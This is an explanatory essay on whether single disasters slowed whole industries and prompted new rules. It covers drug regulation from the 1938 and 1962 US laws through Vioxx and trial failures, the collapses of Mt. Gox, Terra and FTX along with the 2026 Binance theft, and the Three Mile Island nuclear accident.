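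A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The bill's supporters were fighting to stop opponents from removing its most important provisions. The deaths ended the delay and led to a new section requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. A company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

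*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common explanation for laws like this one, which it calls the tragedy narrative. In this account, a dramatic event angers the public, and politicians respond by regulating. A competing explanation, capture theory, holds that industries get the regulation they want.

Public anger can't fully explain the 1938 Act. As the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time, a drug called dinitrophenol had already killed and blinded people, and Congress had not acted. The Elixir deaths came when a bill was well advanced, women's organisations were campaigning for it, and Campbell was ready to explain what the disaster meant. He argued that such deaths would continue as long as any manufacturer could sell a new drug at will, rather than presenting the disaster as one chemist's mistake. Reason's *The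 Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter, describes how FDA officials repeatedly used such opportunities to gain power.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. The drug damaged babies in the womb, often leaving them with severely shortened arms and legs. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide, half of them German, and around 40% died at birth or soon after, according to the German broadcaster DW.

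Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in November 1961. In 1970 it paid German victims 100 million marks, and the criminal trial of its owner and eight executives ended without a verdict, according to DW. The company still exists. Grünenthal's *Thalidomide* describes the foundation it set up for survivors in 2012 and a 2021 apology by a member of the family that owns the company.

The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Yet the disaster led to a stricter American law, which grew out of a bill meant to lower drug prices. In hearings in 1959 and 1960, Senator Estes Kefauver had accused drug companies of enormous mark-ups. According to KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu*, one of his proposals would have let competitors make a patented drug after three years in return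 for royalties. Another would have denied patents to slightly altered drugs unless they worked significantly better than the originals.

The industry resisted, and Kefauver's bill seemed doomed. *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) is a National Library of Medicine interview with a government lawyer who worked on the legislation. In its introduction, the historian Richard McFadyen concludes that Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide. Ellenbogen recalled that his department had been planning its own changes to drug testing long before Kefauver proposed his. When the chance to legislate came in 1962, Congress therefore had proposals on both prices and testing. It dropped most of Kefauver's price measures and passed the testing rules, which had a much clearer connection to deformed babies.

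The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also required companies to submit a plan to the FDA before testing a drug on people, gave the agency control over advertising claims, and ended the rule that applications were approved automatically after 60 days.

The 1962 rules only loosely addressed the problem thalidomide had exposed. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that it worked would not have kept it off the market. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, quotes two drug researchers who believe the FDA would still have approved it under those rules. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are, so routine animal tests could have missed the danger.

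The rules on human testing had a better justification. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets for supposed research. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 known to be pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

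### Did the 1962 rules slow the industry?

Far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) counted drugs with an active substance never before sold in the United States.

| Period | New drugs | Their share of prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 5.5% |

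The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the amendments for a fall in new drugs, from an average of 43 a year in the decade before 1962 to 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib's summary of his work. He measured how the number of new drugs had followed demand for medicine between 1948 and 1962. He then used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared later under the old rules, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

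He also estimated the effect on patients. They saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. But they lost $300–400 million a year because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year. He found no significant gain in safety up to that point.

The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962. Peltzman knew this, and his model allowed for earlier changes in demand. Its more serious weakness was that it counted everything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Scientists might have run short of easy discoveries, or better methods of detecting side effects might have made testing more expensive. Thalidomide itself might have made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that this caution would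 have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

There is only weak evidence for the FDA's other argument, that the drugs that disappeared were mostly unimportant and the number of truly valuable ones had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman used ratings by hospitals and medical experts, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. The falling share of sales in the table is also evidence against it. If only useless drugs had disappeared, each remaining drug should have sold well enough to keep the share from falling so far.

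Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from the other explanations by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies could draw on the same scientific knowledge and had at least as much reason to be cautious, since thalidomide had been on sale there. But Britain did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. The researchers divided the number of new drugs discovered in each country by companies' research spending about five years earlier. The table sets each country's result for 1966–70 at 100.

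| Period | New drugs per research dollar, United States | New drugs per research dollar, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except the American law, then the law left American research about half as productive as it would otherwise have been.

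A regression gave a similar answer. In simplified form, the equation was

log(new drugs ÷ research spending) = a + b × D + time trend

where D is 0 before 1962 and 1 from then on. The researchers assumed that American productivity would otherwise have fallen after 1960 at the British rate of about 15% a year. They estimated b at −0.85. Since e to the power of −0.85 is about 0.43, each research dollar produced only 43% as many new drugs as it otherwise would have, and the cost of each drug rose by a factor of 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave figures as low as 1.8. Even the low figure would make the law responsible for more than a third of the total increase in costs.

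These estimates could be too low, because Britain also introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet the American rules. They could also be too high, because the British figures include only two years before 1962. If British research happened to go badly in those years, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the American law. The early 1970s offer some support for the comparison, since British productivity fell by more than half when Britain tightened its own rules, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

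The 1962 rules were therefore probably a cause of the sector's slowdown in new products, although not the only one. Companies spent several times as much on research but got fewer drugs from it.

How officials applied the law also mattered. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one sceptical official could block them. Congress gave officials little reason to approve drugs faster. In the 1970s, the FDA's commissioner said that he could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

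William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain, concluded that America had lost more than it gained from its caution. Practolol was one of the heart drugs that American patients could not get. Its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. By 1974 Wardell was telling Congress that the FDA had improved markedly, without any change to the 1962 law.

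### Vioxx and the drugs that worked the same way

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, belonged to a class of drugs called COX-2 inhibitors. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. COX-2 inhibitors mainly block the other, COX-2, so they cause fewer ulcers. But COX-2 also helps produce a substance that prevents blood clots. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in long-term users.

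Merck lost about a quarter of its stock-market value that day. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. Vioxx's sales of about $2.5 billion a year were only around a tenth of Merck's total, and the company could afford to buy a large rival, Schering-Plough, in 2009.

On the day Merck withdrew Vioxx, Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen blamed the whole class of COX-2 inhibitors. Pfizer, which made the two main competing drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, told American Medical News (2004) that each drug in the class had a distinct chemical structure and should not have the same side effects. A professor of medicine quoted in the same article said it was unclear whether the danger was "a class effect or a drug effect".

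Pfizer gained at first, as new prescriptions for its drugs Celebrex and Bextra rose by 25% in the week after Vioxx's withdrawal, according to California Healthline's *Number of COX-2 Inhibitor Prescriptions Decreased by 43% in 2004*. Two-thirds of Vioxx patients who stayed on prescription painkillers switched to another COX-2 inhibitor. That December a trial linked high doses of Celebrex to heart attacks and strokes, and Pfizer's shares fell by about 11% in a day. In April 2005 Pfizer withdrew Bextra at the FDA's request, partly because it could also cause severe skin reactions. Celebrex stayed on the market with a strong warning, but its sales fell from $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005.

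Many patients stopped taking COX-2 inhibitors altogether after Vioxx and Bextra left the market. *Withdrawal of COX-2 Inhibitor Rofecoxib and Valdecoxib* (2006) compares monthly prescriptions per thousand people in an insured population before and after the withdrawals. COX-2 inhibitors fell from 16.5 to 4.8, while older anti-inflammatory painkillers rose from 13.9 to 19.2. The older drugs gained less than half as many prescriptions as the COX-2 inhibitors lost.

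Pfizer had no part in making or testing Vioxx, but its drug Celebrex came under suspicion because the two drugs shared a mechanism. Pfizer's many unrelated drugs did not come under the same suspicion. The FDA also required heart warnings on older prescription painkillers that block the same enzyme. This was a reasonable response to the evidence in 2005, but drugs that share a mechanism can carry different degrees of risk. In 2016 a trial of about 24,000 patients found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no more dangerous to the heart than the older painkillers ibuprofen or naproxen. Pfizer had been at least partly right about Celebrex, but by then the drug had lost its American patent protection.

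Other withdrawals have had mixed effects on competing drugs. *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2008) examined six classes of drugs between 1997 and 2001 and found more evidence that withdrawals hurt the remaining drugs than that they helped them. But it also found that after manufacturers withdrew two diet drugs used in the fen-phen combination in 1997, use of the remaining drugs in the class rose overall, even though more patients stopped taking them. Doctors have to judge whether the remaining drugs share the cause of the harm, which differs by class.

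Three years after Vioxx was withdrawn, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the FDA order companies to study a drug's safety after approval and to change its warnings. It also required a national system for detecting side effects and made companies publish more trial results. In the 1970s, Wardell had called for closer monitoring of drugs after approval, and an expert committee did so again in 2006. Congress put the safety measures into a drug bill it had to pass in 2007 anyway, because the fees that paid for many of the FDA's reviewers were about to expire.

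### Two failures in early trials

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died on September 17, 1999, in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers had given him a modified cold virus, an adenovirus, to carry a working gene into his liver, and the virus set off a fatal immune reaction. Investigators found that the team had not properly reported earlier side effects and had not told volunteers that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. The trial's leader had also founded a company with a financial interest in the research.

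The FDA suspended all of the university's gene therapy trials. By March 2000, federal agencies had announced closer monitoring of such trials across the country. The government did not need a new law, because the FDA already had the power to decide whether trials could go ahead.

American regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017. Gelsinger's death, which people often blame for the delay, was probably only one of several causes. Biotechnology shares crashed in 2000 and 2001, and in 2002 doctors in France discovered that a different kind of gene therapy had given a child leukaemia. The FDA then halted about 30 American trials that used similar viruses. The treatments also didn't work well enough yet. Gelsinger's death probably made money and volunteers harder to find, but nobody can say how many of the 18 years between his death and the approval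 it accounts for. It also helped push researchers away from adenoviruses and towards a milder virus, which the treatment approved in 2017 used.

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and arthritis. The dose was one five-hundredth of one that had not harmed monkeys. Staff gave the men the drug about ten minutes apart, so all six had received it before the first fell ill. Their immune systems attacked their own organs. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

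Investigators found no mistake in how the drug was made or given. TeGenero, the German company that owned it, had about 15 employees and no product on sale, and it filed for insolvency within four months. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued guidance for every company planning a first trial of a potentially risky drug in people. Under the guidance, researchers should treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next. For high-risk drugs, they should base the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in people, rather than only on the amount that animals tolerate.

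Despite the guidance, a volunteer in France died in 2016 in a trial for the Portuguese company Bial, and European regulators tightened the guidance again. Bial, which already had other drugs on sale, stayed in business.

### Why some rules came faster

| Failure | What already existed | Time until new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | A bill introduced in 1933 | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide | Kefauver's bill and his opponents' alternatives, including government proposals on testing | About 11 months after the German withdrawal |
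| Gelsinger's death | Federal control over trials | About 6 months |
| TGN1412 | European regulators' control over trials | About 16 months |
| Vioxx | Ideas for monitoring drugs after approval, but no bill close to passing | 3 years |

Congress moved fastest when a bill was already pending, but a pending bill can also loosen the rules. In November 1997, two months after the fen-phen withdrawals, Congress passed a law meant mainly to speed up the approval of drugs and medical devices. Lawmakers had been working on it before the withdrawals, and the industry supported it. People mostly remember the disasters that led to stricter laws, which makes such laws seem more automatic than they are. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) warns that attention to one notorious drug can also hide older problems within the regulator, which then persist through the reform.

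Because the FDA already existed, it was easier to act against the whole industry. Its staff could propose precise changes after each disaster because they already knew which powers they lacked. After the trial failures, officials could tighten the rules without waiting for lawmakers. California's permit system for driverless cars made it easy to punish one company. Drug regulators also judge each product separately, but they apply the same tests to every company, so a weakness in those tests is a reason to change them for everyone.

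The companies' survival depended on what else they sold and how much the courts made them pay. American Home Products, which sold the withdrawn fen-phen drugs, eventually set aside about $21 billion for claims and survived because it had many other products. Massengill was far smaller, but it survived because a company whose medicine had killed more than 100 people had to pay little under the law in 1937. TeGenero did not survive, because it had nothing to sell except the drug that failed.

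Stricter drug rules also increased the usual advantage that large companies have over newcomers. Seidman cites the drug maker Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages to the FDA for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

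## Did crypto collapses finish the firms or slow the sector?

The collapses of Mt. Gox, Terra and FTX, three of the most damaging in cryptocurrency, destroyed the companies responsible. They also hurt the wider market for a year or more, but the market later grew larger than before. A cryptocurrency is a digital token, and a shared ledger called a blockchain records who owns it. Most people buy tokens on an exchange, which also holds them for customers, much as a bank holds deposits but usually without insurance.

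Some other crypto companies suffered because they had lent money to the failed company, kept assets with it or owned its tokens. Others lost customers who suspected them of the same faults. Bankruptcy filings show who had lent what to whom, which makes it easier to tell financial exposure from blame.

### Mt. Gox

At its height in 2013, the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox handled about 70% of the world's trading in bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency. In February 2014 it stopped withdrawals and went bankrupt, reporting the loss of about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth nearly $500 million. It later found 200,000 of them.

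Mt. Gox at first blamed a weakness in bitcoin's software, which would have made the failure a problem for every exchange. Bitcoin's developers replied that other exchanges knew about the weakness and coped with it. Competitors including Coinbase and Kraken issued a joint statement blaming one company's actions. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they were largely right. Thieves had been emptying Mt. Gox's accounts for years, while the blockchain kept working.

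Customers could move to those competitors, some of which had been taking business from Mt. Gox for months. The market took much longer to recover. Bitcoin fell from more than $1,100 in late 2013 to about $200 in January 2015, and did not pass its old peak until 2017. The collapse of Mt. Gox was only one cause of the decline, which had started in December 2013, when China barred its banks from handling bitcoin. Japan began requiring exchanges to register in April 2017, three years after the collapse.

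### Terra

A stablecoin is a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Most issuers hold a dollar's worth of cash or government debt for each token. TerraUSD, the third-largest stablecoin in early May 2022, relied mainly on a promise that holders could swap each token for a dollar's worth of Luna, a second token that the system created on demand.

When Luna's price is $80, redeeming 80 million TerraUSD creates one million Luna. At $1 it creates 80 million, and at one cent it creates 8 billion. Redemptions therefore increase the supply of Luna, which lowers its price and makes the next redemptions create even more. A rush to redeem set off this spiral in May 2022, and about $40 billion of market value disappeared within days.

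Suspicion spread beyond Terra but fell mostly on coins that shared its design. Tether, the largest stablecoin, briefly slipped to about 95 cents, and holders redeemed around $10 billion of it over the next few weeks. Its issuer paid them, and the price recovered. The supply of USD Coin grew, probably because its issuer, Circle, published more detail about its reserves. The market for stablecoins with reserves later grew to more than $300 billion, while coins of Terra's design almost disappeared. Similarly, after Merck withdrew Vioxx, suspicion fell on other drugs that worked the same way.

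The losses spread through investments and loans to very different businesses. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that had invested heavily in Luna, could not repay its loans. Voyager, which paid customers interest on their tokens, had lent the fund more than $650 million and went bankrupt in July 2022. Voyager had never issued a stablecoin, so its failure is weak evidence of what people thought of Terra's design.

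### FTX

FTX was the third-largest centralised exchange and handled more than $10 billion of trades a day, according to *FTX Collapse* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper traces the exchange's failure to heavy borrowing, the diversion of funds and FTT, a token that FTX had created. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits, and much of Alameda's apparent wealth was in FTT. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on Alameda's finances, and Binance, the largest exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT. Customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

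A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put customers' losses at $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion. FTX's bankruptcy plan promised most customers more than the full value of their claims, but it valued those claims at November 2022 prices. A customer with one bitcoin on FTX had a claim of about $16,900, although a bitcoin was worth more than $60,000 when the court approved the plan in October 2024.

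The companies in the table had very different amounts at stake.

| Company | Connection with FTX or Alameda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BlockFi, a lender | More than $1 billion in loans and frozen deposits | Bankrupt 17 days after FTX |
| Genesis, a lender | $175 million stuck on FTX | Froze withdrawals within a week, bankrupt in January 2023 |
| Silvergate, a bank for crypto companies | FTX supplied less than 10% of its crypto deposits | Lost about two-thirds of those deposits and announced its closure in March 2023 |
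| Crypto.com, an exchange | Less than $10 million, according to its chief executive | Faced a rush of withdrawals and survived |

BlockFi and Genesis failed mainly because of their exposure to other failed firms, though Genesis had already lost far more on loans to Three Arrows Capital than it lost on FTX. Silvergate was hurt more by withdrawals from customers other than FTX. Its deposits from crypto companies fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in three months. Even if FTX held a full 10% of those deposits, it accounts for only $1.2 billion of the $8.1 billion drop. Other customers withdrew the rest, some because they distrusted the bank and some because they needed cash. Crypto.com had almost no exposure to FTX, but its customers had a separate reason to worry because it had just admitted sending $400 million of tokens to another exchange by mistake, though it got them back.

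Customers also withdrew from companies far from FTX. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) found that withdrawals by small customers of Austrian crypto companies rose, most visibly between November 8 and 12. Larger institutions also moved big sums, though they may not have moved all of it out of fear.

People who distrust exchanges can trade on decentralised ones, where software matches buyers and sellers and nobody has to hand over their tokens. A later version of *On The Quality Of Cryptocurrency Markets* (2021) tested whether they did, by comparing trading in the two months before and after the bankruptcy:

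effect = (change on centralised exchanges) − (change on decentralised exchanges)

The study found that trading collapsed on centralised exchanges such as Binance and Kraken and held steady on decentralised ones. It estimated the effect by subtracting the change on decentralised exchanges from the change on centralised ones, which removes whatever affected both equally, such as falling prices. Hypothetically, if trading fell by 30% on centralised exchanges and 2% on decentralised ones, the estimated effect would be −28 percentage points.

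People therefore seem to have traded less rather than moved their trading elsewhere. Blame probably explains some of the fall, but Alameda had been a major trader on other companies' exchanges, so its disappearance would have reduced their business even if every other customer had stayed. Outside crypto, the damage was small. *Information Flow in the FTX Bankruptcy* (2024) found significant losses for bitcoin and other large tokens but no effect on traditional markets.

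### The two years after FTX

Bitcoin fell from about $21,000 in early November 2022 to below $16,000 later that month. It was back above $20,000 by mid-January and approached $90,000 two years after the bankruptcy. Trading took longer to recover. In the summer of 2023, ordinary purchases and sales on centralised exchanges fell to their lowest level in about four years, but total trading, including derivatives, set a record in November 2024.

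Investment in new companies recovered least. Venture capital firms put roughly $30 billion into crypto start-ups in 2022, about $10 billion in 2023 and only slightly more in 2024. Venture funding across all industries fell by about 38% in 2023. At that rate, crypto start-ups would have received nearly $19 billion that year, $8 billion or $9 billion more than they did. FTX's collapse probably contributed to the gap, but so did Terra's collapse, the lenders' failures and investors' growing enthusiasm for AI. Crypto funding had been falling since the spring of 2022, months before FTX failed.

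### European rules and American lawsuits

The European Union negotiated its main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, before FTX failed. The European Commission proposed it in September 2020, negotiators reached a deal in June 2022, and member states endorsed the text in early October, a month before FTX's failure. The law looks like a response to FTX because the European Parliament gave its final approval in April 2023. Terra's collapse may have influenced the last weeks of bargaining over stablecoins.

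In the United States, FTX's failure helped kill a Senate bill that would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, more power over crypto trading. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill, and his support became an embarrassment. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead relied on existing laws. It brought 46 crypto enforcement actions in 2023, up from 30 in 2022. In June 2023 it sued Binance and Coinbase for operating unregistered exchanges. It also accused Binance, but not Coinbase, of mixing customers' money with its own. Coinbase was a bystander to FTX's fraud, yet the SEC's case threatened its whole American business.

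Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, but prosecutors had been investigating it since 2018. FTX's collapse therefore didn't start the case, though it may have made it more urgent. Binance admitted breaking laws against money laundering and sanctions evasion and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned and later served four months in prison.

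### How the industry undid the crackdown

Coinbase had more reason to fight than General Motors, the owner of Cruise, because it had no business outside crypto. General Motors could close its robotaxi business and go on selling cars. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money for Fairshake, a political fund that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. It used about $40 million of that to help defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee. Donald Trump promised crypto supporters that he would fire the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and Gensler left on the day Trump took office.

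The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and its case against Binance in May. Trump pardoned Zhao that October. The SEC could reverse course quickly because the crackdown consisted largely of lawsuits, which a new chair can drop within weeks. The drug-testing rules of 1962 have lasted much longer, partly because only Congress can repeal them.

Congress passed a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It requires issuers to hold a dollar in safe assets for every dollar of tokens, a protection that TerraUSD had lacked. But the law came three years after Terra's collapse, and the industry strongly supported it. The largest American issuers already kept such reserves, so the law required little change from them and gave their product official approval.

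The effect of the industry's money is hard to measure. Fairshake's advertisements mostly avoided mentioning crypto, and Brown ran in a state that Trump won by 11 points. Courts had also weakened the SEC's position. A 2023 ruling led the SEC to approve funds that hold bitcoin, and these funds began trading in January 2024. Two months later, well before the election, bitcoin passed its 2021 record. The recovery gave the surviving companies more money to spend on politics, so it was partly a cause of the change in policy as well as a result.

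### The 2026 theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in tokens from Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. The FBI blamed North Korea. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) quotes the analysis firm Elliptic calling the hack "almost certainly the single largest known theft of any kind". Binance stopped withdrawals and promised to cover the losses with its own money.

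Binance resumed withdrawals on November 1. Over about the next two days, customers took out $4.72 billion more than they put in, about 3% of the assets on the platform, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026). FTX had faced withdrawals of similar size and failed because it had spent its customers' deposits. Binance could pay its customers, and said it had already replaced 95% of what the thieves took.

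Rival exchanges took in much less money than customers withdrew from Binance. *Binance Reopening Shifts Stress Test to Withdrawals as Bitcoin ETF Outflows Deepen* (2026), from 01 Capital, gives an early count of $3.64 billion in net withdrawals from Binance and $564 million in net deposits at the rivals it tracked, or about 15% as much. Customers may have moved the rest to other exchanges or into their own wallets. Shares in listed exchanges fell after the theft, and investors took a net $643 million out of American bitcoin funds the next day, although those funds don't generally keep their bitcoin with Binance. The competitive effect was therefore small, and there were also signs of contagion.

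Prices moved surprisingly little. Binance's own token fell by 6% or 7% in a day. Bitcoin fell to a six-week low of $76,368 but was back above $78,000 by November 2. The attack resembled a 2025 theft from another exchange, Bybit, and Chang and Rim's experiments suggest that repeated failures at different companies make people blame the industry. Binance's promise to repay its customers may have prevented that reaction, and the cause of the attack may have helped. Yam News' *川普回應幣安63億美元駭案* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the reaction in Washington, says the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, stressed that the weakness came from someone's laptop and not from the blockchain.

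A warning about technology that all of crypto uses came with a much larger fall. In early December, American agencies and technology companies urged businesses to upgrade their encryption because AI and future quantum computers might break it. Bitcoin lost 25% in five days, and experts mainly blamed those warnings, according to ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026). The comparison with the theft is imperfect because investors also expected higher interest rates, and because ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, fell only 8% in a week although it relies on similar cryptography.

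Binance's main regulator, in Abu Dhabi, is reviewing only that exchange. The review covers its governance, its outside suppliers and how much it keeps in wallets connected to the internet. The News International reports in *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026) that by December 7 the regulator had not formally found that suppliers were to blame.

People in Washington used the theft to argue for what they already wanted. Selig said it showed why foreign exchanges should be able to register with the CFTC, which had proposed new crypto rules on October 5, more than three weeks before the theft. Senator Cynthia Lummis and an industry group called for the Clarity Act, a bill to set national rules for crypto trading. Lummis argued the bill would have helped companies freeze suspicious transfers, but a campaigner for stricter financial rules disputed how much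 it would help.

The Clarity Act had failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). Yam News attributes Democrats' reluctance to the Trump family's crypto holdings, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The theft did not remove that objection, and the bill was still stalled in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026).

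## Can one accident slow a whole industry, and how do rivals protect themselves?

An accident can slow a whole industry, but people may also blame it for a slowdown that had already begun. Writers on AI often cite nuclear power as an example. Just Security (2025), an online journal, warns that a large AI disaster could turn the public against AI, much as Three Mile Island turned Americans against reactors. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before that accident.

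### What happened at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pumps failed at one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor's core melted.

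The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. About 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. For 18 years, Pennsylvania's health department followed more than 30,000 people who lived within five miles of the plant, and it found no unusual health trends. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, says the only detectable effect was psychological stress. But about 140,000 people left their homes, according to the newsletter The Option Space. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

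The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then tightened its rules for every plant. Utilities had to improve operators' training, control-room instruments and safety equipment. They also had to report significant events immediately and practise for emergencies several times a year. The NRC expanded its programme of resident inspectors so that at least two worked full-time at each plant.

The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, faced a clean-up that cost more than $1 billion. It could not restart its undamaged reactor until 1985, as Physics Today notes, but it stayed in business.

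Investors also marked down other utilities. Bowen, Castanias and Daley's *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983) covered 83 of them. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*, gives the results five weeks after the accident:

| Utilities | Average change in share value |
|---|---|
| All 83 | −4.0% |
| Those with at least 20% nuclear capacity | −6.6% |
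| Those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which built the one that failed | −6.9% |

The companies that most resembled the owner of Three Mile Island lost the most. Aktar's study of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl found larger losses at utilities that already had trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and at those with reactors near large populations. This suggests that investors expected stricter rules as well as more accidents.

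Not every study agrees. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident* found losses with the usual method, but none after allowing for a change in how strongly the shares followed the market. If the accident lowered share prices by making the shares riskier, that correction may remove part of its effect. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* found no significant change in how strongly nuclear utilities' shares followed the market. Bonds provide separate evidence of contagion. Aktar describes a 1986 study that found investors demanded more interest from all electric utilities after the accident, and much more from those with nuclear plants.

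### Reactor orders before 1979

Orders for new American reactors fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. About 95% of the fall therefore came before the accident. The average time to build a plant had also risen, from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Costs had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because the government had already tightened regulations.

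The researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011) examined whether the accident caused the American industry's decline and attributed much of the decline to weaker demand. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, but by only about 3% a year by the late 1970s. Demand nearly doubles in ten years at the faster rate but rises by only about a third at the slower one, so utilities that had planned for 7% growth no longer needed many of their new plants. From 1975 to 1984, utilities had at least 30% more capacity than they needed at peak demand, compared with the usual 15–20%.

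Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that took a decade to build. France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays too, without a comparable accident. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island.

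The accident probably made the slowdown worse. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* reports that by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. But it attributes the delays and cancellations to weak demand, financing problems and competition from coal as well as to the accident.

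Estimates of the accident's own effect differ widely. It can't have caused more than about 60% of American cancellations, and the true share must be lower because high interest rates and surplus capacity continued after 1979. Csereklyei's *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, which covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, found that Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect on construction starts. Just Security reports an analysis that associates the accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. But construction had been declining since 1975, according to the research institute DIW Berlin, so simply comparing the years before and after 1979 would attribute too much to the accident.

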